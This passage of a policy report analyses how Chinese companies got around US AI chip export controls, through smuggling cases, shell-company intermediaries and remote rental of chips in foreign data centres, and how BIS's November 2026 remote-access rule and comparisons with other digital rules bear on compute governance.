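But Grunewald cites another allegation, reported by The Information, a technology news outlet, that one broker helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The report relies on two people who know the broker, and some of the chips may have been Megaspeed's. If the chips arrived before 2026 and none are already on Epoch AI's list, they would outnumber the 157,000 that are.

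Adding them to the list and dividing by 25% again would be a mistake, though, because Epoch AI's diversion estimate already implies about 400,000 H100e of undiscovered smuggling, and this could be a large part of it. Finding it would mean that the detection rate had risen. That would make the low estimates less plausible, but it wouldn't necessarily raise the middle one.

### What the H20 ban suggests about demand

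The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision that summer. If smuggling depends on what buyers can get legally, it should have risen during the ban and fallen afterwards.

The first part of that prediction has some support. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China between April and July, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100e, or roughly 15,000 a month. H20 sales had been supplying about the same computing power each month, for a total of some 220,000 H100e in a little over a year. But this doesn't show that smuggled chips replaced the lost H20s. The $1 billion includes all the smuggling that reporters found in those months, some of which would have happened without the ban. The H20 is also better at running finished models than its H100e figure suggests.

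The most popular smuggled chip during the ban was the B200, which had only recently become widely available and was far more powerful than the H20. Some customers would therefore have wanted it even if they could buy H20s. Epoch AI's model can't show how much the ban increased smuggling, because it assumes higher sales during the ban based on the same newspaper report.

In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to a summary by OODA Loop, that people in the industry thought smuggling had become harder in recent months, partly because of American pressure. There may have been both more buyers and tougher enforcement, since a shortage also attracts sellers willing to take greater risks.

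The reversal was a poor test of the second part because China then restricted H20 imports, so lawful sales didn't resume as expected. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall at first, but Epoch AI says it is unclear whether the illegal trade later recovered.

Demand therefore probably affects the smuggling rate. The 2025 episode shows that a smuggling estimate depends on which chips companies could buy legally at the time, though not how large the effect is. For most of 2024 and early 2025, Chinese companies could legally buy a fairly useful Nvidia chip. A rule that cut off all such chips would give them more reason to smuggle.

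### Smuggling in 2026

Grunewald and Fist's model covers only 2024, and the other two stop at the end of 2025. For 2026, Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together make up almost half of China's compute, but gives no separate total for smuggling. In *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, Ferreira (2026) described continuing sales in September. That month, C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, published an analysis of diverted chips that it said "almost certainly" understated the volume. The analysis covered only six months of government records and counted only chips that documents named explicitly.

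Lawful supply has remained small despite the looser rules. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China between December 2025, when the US government allowed their sale, and November 2026. Together they provide about a twelfth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2025. Chinese chips aren't close to filling the gap either, as Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Demand for smuggled chips has therefore probably stayed high, but investigators have disrupted several of the largest known smuggling operations, so the total amount smuggled could have risen or fallen.

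## Shell companies and the speed of detection

In nearly every published case of chip smuggling, a company that looked like an ordinary customer ordered the chips, told the seller they were for a permitted user or destination, and then sent them to China. Some of these companies were shells, and others had real businesses. Where the dates are known, the schemes usually ran for one to three years before anyone stopped them, which is several times as long as a large training run takes.

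Much of the record still consists of allegations. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers five American prosecutions with 14 defendants. These cases include some guilty pleas and judgments, and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

### Dummy servers in the Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the three had an unnamed company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that the company then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

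Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as orders grew. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) recounts the prosecutors' allegation that Liaw and Chang got the holds removed and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data centre space. In August 2025, the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. According to the indictment, the auditors were looking at non-working replicas, and the real servers had already gone to China. If Epoch AI is right that the case involved about 80,000 chips, and each server held the usual eight, even 2,107 real servers would have held only about a fifth of the chips.

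The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection for December. Prosecutors say security cameras recorded Sun and another broker moving serial-number labels onto the dummies beforehand. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The four counts were for conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes, which dates the plea agreement to 12 November, reports that Sun must give information and testimony if prosecutors want it. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the three deceived it.

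The plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it doesn't establish how large the scheme was or what Liaw and Chang did. Prosecutors say the $510 million worth of servers most clearly traced to China went there between late April and mid-May 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped sales to much of Southeast Asia, was due to take effect on 15 May, so the rush may have been an attempt to ship the servers before the caps applied.

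At the average price and chip mix in Epoch AI's figures for the case, $510 million would buy about 29,000 H100e. If a single developer had all of them and could run them as one cluster, it could do 10^26 operations in about 100 days. It could therefore have finished a training run at California's threshold around the time of the August audit, well before the Commerce Department's inspection.

### Straw buyers and small resellers

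In a sworn affidavit, Commerce Department agent Tyler Fox described a second network that began no later than November 2023 (Fox, 2025, *Criminal Complaint*). The affidavit supports the charges against Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia technology company. The network's members allegedly bought Nvidia chips through straw purchasers, who claimed the customers were in the United States or in countries such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", apparently a fake company, and the export paperwork described the chips as adapters.

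Agents were already investigating when they received information on 10 May 2025 about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, an undercover agent went there and saw people changing the labels. BIS then detained the chips. The buyers thought the undercover agent had stolen them. One buyer allegedly offered $1 million for their return if the group could inspect them first, and Yuan helped send the inspectors. The seizure therefore exposed people whom investigators had not previously identified. According to Fox, Yuan joined the conspiracy only on about 21 May, after BIS had found the chips.

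The wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, led to guilty pleas in October 2025 from Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston businessman, and his company, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). The Justice Department says that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and that agents seized more than $50 million in chips. These figures may overlap because the first includes failed attempts.

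Janford Realtor, a Florida firm that never took part in a property deal despite its name, is closer to the usual picture of a shell company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes an alleged conspiracy by four people, running from September 2023 to November 2025, that sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand and received more than $3.89 million from China to pay for the scheme. The A100s had already gone when law enforcement stopped two further shipments of newer, better chips, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 separate H200s.

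The FBI's case against Greg Lui, who ran an established California reseller called EarthMade Computer, is much larger. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced Lui's arrest on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that Lui sent servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, using false documents that named permitted users. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months. Shipping companies normally move other people's goods, so payments this large from two of them would have been a warning sign to anyone who saw the accounts.

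One of Lui's alleged orders was for 27 servers costing about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers. An accomplice later told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China. Lui was arrested almost two years after the last Malaysian payment that prosecutors describe.

Some attempts fail before any chips move. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng and two others tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them through Thailand. Nvidia told The Daily Signal that the group had failed its checks and received no chips from it. The case shows that vetting can work, but not how often it does, because an applicant who passes by deception leaves no record of it.

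### The inspection in Taiwan

Nvidia and Supermicro had a stricter procedure for their newest servers in Taiwan. Buyers had to be on an approved list, state who would use the servers and where, and agree not to resell them. Orders of more than eight servers also required a site visit.

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people, including a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two at Supermicro's, over an order for 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), a company called Flying Tiger allegedly got onto the approved list and said it would install the servers in a rented data centre. The defendants allegedly knew that the site had too little electricity and bandwidth for them, but the Nvidia manager told the company that the checks were complete. TNW (2026) reports that this manager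 and a Supermicro employee had taken unsuspecting colleagues to see the site.

Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China. According to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong. The other 56 were supposed to go to a company in Japan, but Taiwanese customs officials noticed irregularities and stopped them, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Customs therefore stopped 43% of the order after a company inspection meant to protect the whole order had failed.

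The profits help explain why insiders might take part. A B300 server sells for around $1 million in China, nearly double the American price, according to TNW. The head of Flying Tiger, who is still at large, allegedly made more than $21.2 million from the 74 servers, or about $286,000 per server. Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four of the defendants. The main charges are breach of trust and forgery, so the case depends on the lies told to Nvidia and Supermicro.

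### Intermediaries with a real business

Unlike Janford Realtor, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed runs real data centres. Such a company has a good reason to buy thousands of chips, so a large order isn't suspicious in itself. Nvidia counted Megaspeed's chips twice, and the first count left about 50,000 missing. The dispute over the two counts remains open. In late November 2026, members of Congress and some states were asking whether Nvidia had skirted the export rules, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who would report to Huang and the board.

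Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that 2,107 fake servers passed a physical count. Nvidia's second count of Megaspeed's chips is therefore strong evidence only if the inspectors chose which machines to examine and checked that they worked.

Huawei's orders from TSMC through an intermediary may have supplied more computing power than all the smuggling of finished chips. US rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since September 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on the Entity List, then ordered dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing) that were later found in Huawei's Ascend AI chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated the number of dies at about 2.9 million, and Gregory Allen of CSIS estimated more than two million. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

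Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two of these dies and has about 80% of an H100's theoretical speed, so 2.9 million dies could provide almost 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e. The usable amount from the dies is smaller than 1.2 million, because Huawei also needed scarce high-bandwidth memory and lost some dies to assembly faults.

TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, exposed the arrangement in October 2024 when it found a TSMC die in a Huawei product. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. The case bears on the argument that a narrow supply chain is easy to monitor, because TSMC apparently didn't recognise whose chip it was making, even though it had the design in its own factory and was the only company that could have refused the order.

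### How long the schemes lasted

The next table includes another American case, against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both of California. GigaLaw's *Chinese Nationals in California Charged with Illegally Shipping AI Chips* reports that prosecutors accuse them of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips between October 2022, the month the controls began, and July 2025. Delays in the table run from the earliest alleged activity to the event named.

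| Case | Status | Volume | Delay | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | One guilty plea, otherwise alleged | $2.5 billion ordered, at least $510 million sent to China | About 2 years to the Commerce inspection | Unclear, though company holds and audits came earlier |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty, otherwise alleged | At least $160 million exported or attempted | 18 months to the warehouse discovery | Information about pallets in a warehouse |
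| Janford Realtor | Alleged | 400 A100s exported, two shipments stopped | 26 months to the arrests | Unclear |
| Greg Lui | Alleged | More than $300 million | About 3 years to the arrest | Unclear |
| Geng and Yang | Alleged | Tens of millions of dollars | 33 months to the last exports | Unclear |
| Flying Tiger | Alleged | 74 of 130 servers | 11–18 months to the investigation | Irregularities noticed by customs |
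| Megaspeed | Disputed, inquiries open | 50,000 of 136,000 chips missing at first count | Unclear | Audit at the US government's request |
| Sophgo and Huawei | Sophgo listed, denies involvement | About 2.9 million dies | Unclear | Outside laboratory took apart a Huawei product |

The starting dates are uncertain. For the Supermicro case, China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) gives October 2023, while Freifeld gives 2024. The choice of starting event matters even more for Janford Realtor. Its alleged conspiracy began 26 months before the arrests, but its first chips left at most about 13 months before them.

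Arrests also come later than discovery. Fox signed the complaint against Yuan more than six months after agents learned of the New Jersey warehouse. Investigators may have known about Lui or Janford Realtor for just as long before making an arrest, so the delays in the table that end with an arrest are probably longer than the time detection took.

Although some of its entries overstate the time to discovery, the table may understate the typical delay for all smuggling, because it can include only schemes that somebody has discovered. The controls were four years old in October 2026, so no known breach of them can have lasted longer than that, and the best-hidden operations from 2023 may still be missing. A table compiled in December 2025 would have left out Lui, whose case has one of the longest delays.

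The known discoveries had little in common, except that most depended on someone handling the goods. People at a warehouse, a customs post and a laboratory each found something that the sales documents concealed. Checking documents was less effective because the seller relied on ones that the suspects had written.

### Listing companies by name

The US government usually responds to an intermediary by putting it on the Entity List. Listing brings a licence requirement, and banks and suppliers often drop a listed company altogether. This can badly damage a company with factories, staff and a reputation, but a shell company has little to lose because its owners can register another one within days and order under the new name. BIS can list the new firm only after identifying it, gathering evidence and getting other government departments to agree.

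BIS has tried to get around this problem by listing addresses as well as companies. In June 2024, it added eight Hong Kong addresses that many suspected shell companies had shared. A new firm at one of those addresses is covered from its first day, but a firm can avoid the listing by using a different address.

Another gap was that, until 2025, listing a parent company didn't automatically cover its subsidiaries. BIS listed Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, in March 2023, but didn't list several of its subsidiaries until March 2025. In the meantime, exporters had to treat the connection to Inspur as a warning sign, but could lawfully supply many goods to the unlisted subsidiaries.

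The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued on 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any company that is at least 50% owned by listed firms. Indirect ownership counts, and the shares of different listed firms are added together, so a company is covered if one listed firm owns 30% of it and another owns 20%. The rule also shifts work from BIS to exporters, who have to find out who owns their customers.

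The rule was in force for only six weeks before BIS suspended it, effective 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. Under the suspension notice, the rule would return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again, so whether it currently binds exporters depends on any later notice.

The 50% rule would probably not have stopped the cases above even if it had been in force. Two of the accused owned Janford Realtor, Lui owned EarthMade, and Flying Tiger was a Taiwanese company run by two of the suspects. None of these companies appears to have belonged to a listed firm. The rule is useful against a large company that buys through its own subsidiaries, but someone setting up a shell can put it in another person's name. The rule would not have covered Honor either, because Huawei had sold the whole business.

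The ban on advanced chips for China applies whether or not the buyer is listed, so smugglers give a false destination as well as a false name. EconoTimes reports that in a Los Angeles case, the papers for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore looked valid because exports to those countries didn't need licences at the time. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department said that advanced chips for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States. That requirement covers most of the Southeast Asian routes in these cases, but not the route through Japan or shipments whose buyer is falsely described as American.

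### Western chips in Russia

The export controls on Russia are a larger test of what intermediaries can do when many governments restrict the same goods. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies banned exports of a wide range of electronics to Russia. That June, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said global chip exports to Russia had fallen by 90%.

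The fall didn't last. Traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates began supplying the same kinds of goods, many of them made by Western companies. The KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, estimated that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia imported about $8.8 billion worth of "battlefield goods", a category that includes chips and other parts found in Russian weapons. The total was only 10% lower than before the sanctions.

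But that comparison is in dollars, and Russia was paying much more for each item. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that prices of export-controlled goods sold from China to Russia had risen by 87% since 2021, compared with 9% for the same goods sold elsewhere. If prices rose by 87% for everything the KSE Institute counted, Russia was spending 90% as much as before and getting about 48% as many goods. This estimate is rough, because the two studies cover different goods and periods, and part of the price rise could reflect a move to better products. Still, the controls may have halved the quantity of goods even though spending had almost recovered.

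The effect of a cut of that size depends on what the buyer needs. A missile uses a few dozen chips, many of which cost a few dollars and are available from distributors worldwide. Russia's arms makers can pay nearly double for such parts without raising the price of a missile much, and they can get priority over civilian customers when supplies are short. The same premium would add hundreds of millions of dollars to the price of a cluster of 30,000 AI chips, and a developer that obtained only half of the chips would need about twice as long to finish its training run.

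## Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres

A Chinese developer can train a model on banned chips without smuggling any into China. Until November 2026, it could lawfully rent them from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia and use them over the internet, which is called remote access. By the available estimates, remote access gave Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling did.

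### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply when goods, software or technology move to another country or change hands, and renting a chip remotely involves neither. In January 2009, BIS issued an opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip controls, introduced almost 14 years after the first opinion, left it in place.

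The licence requirement depended on who received the chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the recipient is elsewhere. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed this duty but did not order data centre operators acting in good faith to stop. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to obtain a server, but its parent could rent the same server from a Malaysian firm without a licence.

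Chinese companies train their models in Malaysia and Thailand, according to the Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a firm related to Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Tencent has acknowledged that it will have less advanced compute now that the United States has restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. By August 2026, a US agency was mapping Chinese rentals of foreign chips, after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, drew attention to them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

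The legality of some past arrangements is now in dispute. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule makes "contestable" assertions about earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. If BIS can show that some of these data centres broke the older rules, part of what analysts have counted as avoidance was evasion.

### How much compute Chinese companies use abroad

Cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 post, adds that they don't appear to give the figure to the US government either. Researchers have a better idea of how many chips are physically in China, because they can estimate that number from factory output and trade.

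| Source | Date | Compute used abroad | Share of China's AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | End of 2025 | About 1 million H100e | About 36% |
| South China Morning Post | 2026 | About 1 million H100e | – |
| South China Morning Post | End of 2027, forecast | 2.8 million H100e | – |
| Institute for Progress | End of 2027, forecast | – | About a third |

The South China Morning Post figures come from Avdeev (2026), *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of the newspaper's article. The last row comes from Chan (2026), *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, which cites a study by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. If both forecasts are right, China's total would reach about 8.4 million H100e by the end of 2027, three times ChinaTalk's figure for the end of 2025. Both forecasts date from October 2026, so they are now most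 useful as estimates of what China could lose under the new rule.

Smuggled chips alone were 16% of ChinaTalk's total, but the share more than triples if chips used abroad also count as circumvention.

**Smuggled or used abroad: 1.45 million ÷ 2.8 million ≈ 52%**

This is an upper estimate of circumvention, since some of the chips abroad may be models that Chinese companies could have bought legally at home. But it is close to Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's compute in 2026. Counting only smuggling would have missed most of the ways around the controls.

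### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS published an interim final rule on 19 November that took effect the same day and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. The rule also removed the unenforced control on model weights.

The rule still regulates chips rather than computing. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. This applies wherever the data centre is, and it also covers companies based elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of those places.

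Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. Morrison Foerster explains that sites are counted together if they are networked to share resources and work as a whole. The licence requirement also continues after the sale. An operator that bought chips for Malaysian customers and later reassigns them to Chinese customers may need a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) describes an exception for computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what videos or products to show people, if companies meet reporting requirements.

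Data centres that already provided significant compute to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for operators that need new Nvidia chips every year, but weaker for those that already have all the chips they want.

A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal and will review applications case by case. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. The American company would still need a licence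 under the first provision if it planned to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

### How large the threshold is

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The H200 has the same processing speed, so its TPP is below the ceiling of 21,000 that the Bureau of Industry and Security set for its class of chips in January 2026.

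**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s**

With B200s, which are about 2.5 times as powerful, the threshold is around 300 chips, or 38 eight-chip servers. The next table shows how long training runs of different sizes would take on 760 H100s, again assuming they run at 40% of their theoretical speed.

| Training run | Training compute | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in the treaty draft | 10^24 FLOP | About 5 weeks |
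| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | About 5 months |
| EU threshold | 10^25 FLOP | About 1 year |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | About 4 years |
| GPT-5 (Epoch AI estimate) | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | About 7 years |
| California threshold | 10^26 FLOP | About 10 years |

A developer that wants to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days needs about 32,000 H100s, 42 times the threshold. Under the rule, Chinese companies can therefore do research abroad, adapt existing models and serve a modest number of users, but they can't train a leading model in a useful time. The threshold isn't low enough to prevent them from training another model like DeepSeek-R1. But because the gap is so large, an operator would host a frontier run by accident only if it misjudged a customer's use very badly.

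The provision on linked sites is meant to stop customers from staying under the threshold by spreading their use across several buildings. It will be harder to apply when a developer rents from several unrelated operators, because the licence duty depends on what the supplier knows, and each operator may know only about its own share of the use.

### Reactions and first adjustments

The rule came out of a political crisis. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and the Commerce Department was facing accusations that it had been slow to act against Megaspeed. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called that arrangement unprecedented in their experience (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access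 to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the government will apply the rule strictly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, considers both robust enforcement and a bargain with China, but describes an outcome between the two as more likely. Officials could easily reach such a compromise through licences, without changing the rule.

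China's government called the restrictions "economic coercion". Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect when the company could train its next models. According to Chan, Lau also thinks Chinese companies will eventually have to rely on domestic chips. Alibaba warned that some of its plans for data centres abroad could suffer. Companies usually try to reassure investors, so Tencent's admission is fairly good evidence that it depended on foreign compute.

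Nvidia had begun to tighten its own terms before the rule. It reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026). *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* quotes the reaction that this "will definitely hurt business". The revenue test is much looser than the new threshold for large providers, because a company with 100,000 chips could meet it while renting tens of thousands to Chinese customers. Nvidia has also stopped shipping H200s to China, even though the US government had allowed some sales.

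Singapore said it was discussing the rule's scope with US officials and looking for ways to keep chips available to legitimate businesses. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply. When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities on 24 November, the Malaysian government told operators not to host or serve them. Malaysia cooperated despite having far more money at stake than the Chinese officials who protected Bitcoin mines. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*.

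The earliest signs of adjustment are in investment and planned projects. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the data centre business, fell by as much as 19% on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A property consultant told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen". These are industry predictions and don't show that Chinese companies are using less compute abroad. Existing arrangements can continue until February, so any drop in use might not appear before then.

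### Renting and smuggling as substitutes

Companies that rented abroad avoided the high prices, lack of servicing and legal risks that come with smuggled chips. Some buyers had reasons to want chips inside China, such as keeping sensitive data at home, but others who might have smuggled chips probably rented abroad instead. Smuggling in 2024 and 2025 could therefore have been considerably higher than estimated if many companies had not had this easier option.

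The new rule could push some of them back. Suppose it ended all the foreign use in ChinaTalk's estimate and Chinese companies replaced a quarter of what they lost with smuggled chips.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled | 452,000 H100e | 702,000 H100e | Up 55% |
| Used abroad | 1 million H100e | 0 | Down 100% |
| Total | 1.45 million H100e | 702,000 H100e | Down 52% |

Smuggling would rise by more than half, but total circumvention would fall by about half, and Chinese companies would lose three-quarters of a million H100e. Someone who followed only the smuggling figures would mistakenly conclude that the controls were failing.

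The quarter is an invented figure, and the real one could be much lower. Smugglers would have to find another 250,000 H100e, more than half of what ChinaTalk estimates they moved in 2024 and 2025 combined, while the new licences make their usual routes through South-east Asia harder to use. But those routes haven't closed. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a C4ADS analysis from September, traced restricted chips to Chinese universities and through South-east Asian intermediaries.

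The chips that Chinese companies have been renting abroad could also end up in China. Owners who lose these customers can look for new ones, but some may be tempted to sell the hardware to China instead. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for high-performance US AI chips that leave or pass through the country. EconoTimes reports that Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether chips imported by Speedmatrix later left lawfully.

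If smuggling rises in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase is due to the remote access rule. Nvidia stopped its H200 sales to China at about the same time, and that alone would give buyers more reason to smuggle.

Some companies may instead keep renting and hide who they are. The rule requires data centres to check whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Shell companies could defeat that check, as they have defeated checks on chip buyers, and renting involves no shipment that a customs officer or warehouse worker might notice. But a data centre can cut off a tenant the same day investigators discover the scheme, whereas smuggled chips keep working after they are discovered.

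## Correcting for the differences between digital rules and compute controls

How often people get around a rule depends on who they are, what an attempt requires and how much they want to succeed. A circumvention rate from one field is evidence about another only to the extent that these conditions match. People who cite VPN use as evidence against compute governance rarely check this, and those who reply that chips are physical objects also tend to give an incomplete argument.

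### The pessimistic argument

Set out in full, the argument from circumvention has four steps:

1. People widely circumvent digital rules.
2. Compute controls are digital rules of the same kind.
3. People will therefore circumvent compute controls about as widely.
4. Compute controls will therefore fail.

People circumvent some digital rules in large numbers, but several of the highest figures, including Australia's, come from rules that companies weren't applying. They aren't evidence that developers could evade a rule that is actually applied. When British internet providers blocked pirate sites under court orders, visits to those sites fell by at least 80%.

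The claim that compute controls are rules of the same kind relies on the word "digital", which covers very different things. An age check is easy to get around because a user can do so alone, in minutes, with existing software. Copying model weights is almost as easy for anyone who has the file. Renting chips under a false name is partly similar, since the renter can lie online, but the provider still has to set aside expensive machines for months. Smuggling a server, which requires moving physical hardware, has little in common with any of these.

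### Comparing the records

The entries below are rough judgements based on each field's record. The costs for training limits assume that the developer buys H100s for about $31,000 each and finishes training in 90 days.

| | Age checks | Piracy blocks | China's Bitcoin mining ban | Chip exports | Training limits | Controls on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who might get round it | Millions of users | Millions of viewers | Thousands of miners | Probably hundreds of traders and buyers | Perhaps dozens of developers | A few thieves or insiders, then anyone after a leak |
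| Cost of an attempt | Nothing, or a few dollars a month | Nothing, or a few dollars a month | Risk of losing machines the miner already owns | About $280,000 or more per server | About $10 million for 10^24 FLOP, $1 billion for 10^26 | High for a theft, almost nothing for a copy |
| Divisible into small pieces | Yes | Yes | Almost completely | Yes, one server at a time | Only with some loss of speed | No need, as one copy is enough |
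| Physical trace | None | None | Power use and heat | Crates and customs records | Strong at 10,000 H100e, weak at 1,000 | Almost none |
| Suppliers a government can press | A few large platforms, many small sites | A few internet providers, many sites | Power companies | Nvidia and TSMC, then many resellers | Chip makers and cloud companies | The developer, until a leak |
| Motive | Curiosity, convenience | Free films | Daily income | Large profit per server | Commercial or military lead | The same lead without the training bill |
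| Help from a state | None | Rare | Some local officials | China allows resale | Possible, and the developer may be a state | Possible, through espionage |

A server costs far more than a VPN and someone has to carry it across a border, which should lower the circumvention rate for chips. But the trade in smuggled chips is very profitable, and it is legal once the chips are in China, both of which should raise it.

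Most of the smuggling probably happens because chips can be shipped in small batches. A trader can move eight at a time and send another crate if customs officers seize one, but a developer has to bring the chips back together to train a large model efficiently. Smuggling is therefore better evidence of how many chips get past the controls than of how many forbidden training runs would follow.

Consumer precedents understate how easily a developer could evade compute controls with a government's help. British teenagers had no such help in getting past age checks, but a government could provide a developer with electricity and land and keep quiet about the project, as the local party chief did for the Fuzhou mine.

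### Borrowing a rate

It helps to split a rate in two before moving it to another field:

**Circumvention rate = share who try × share of those who succeed**

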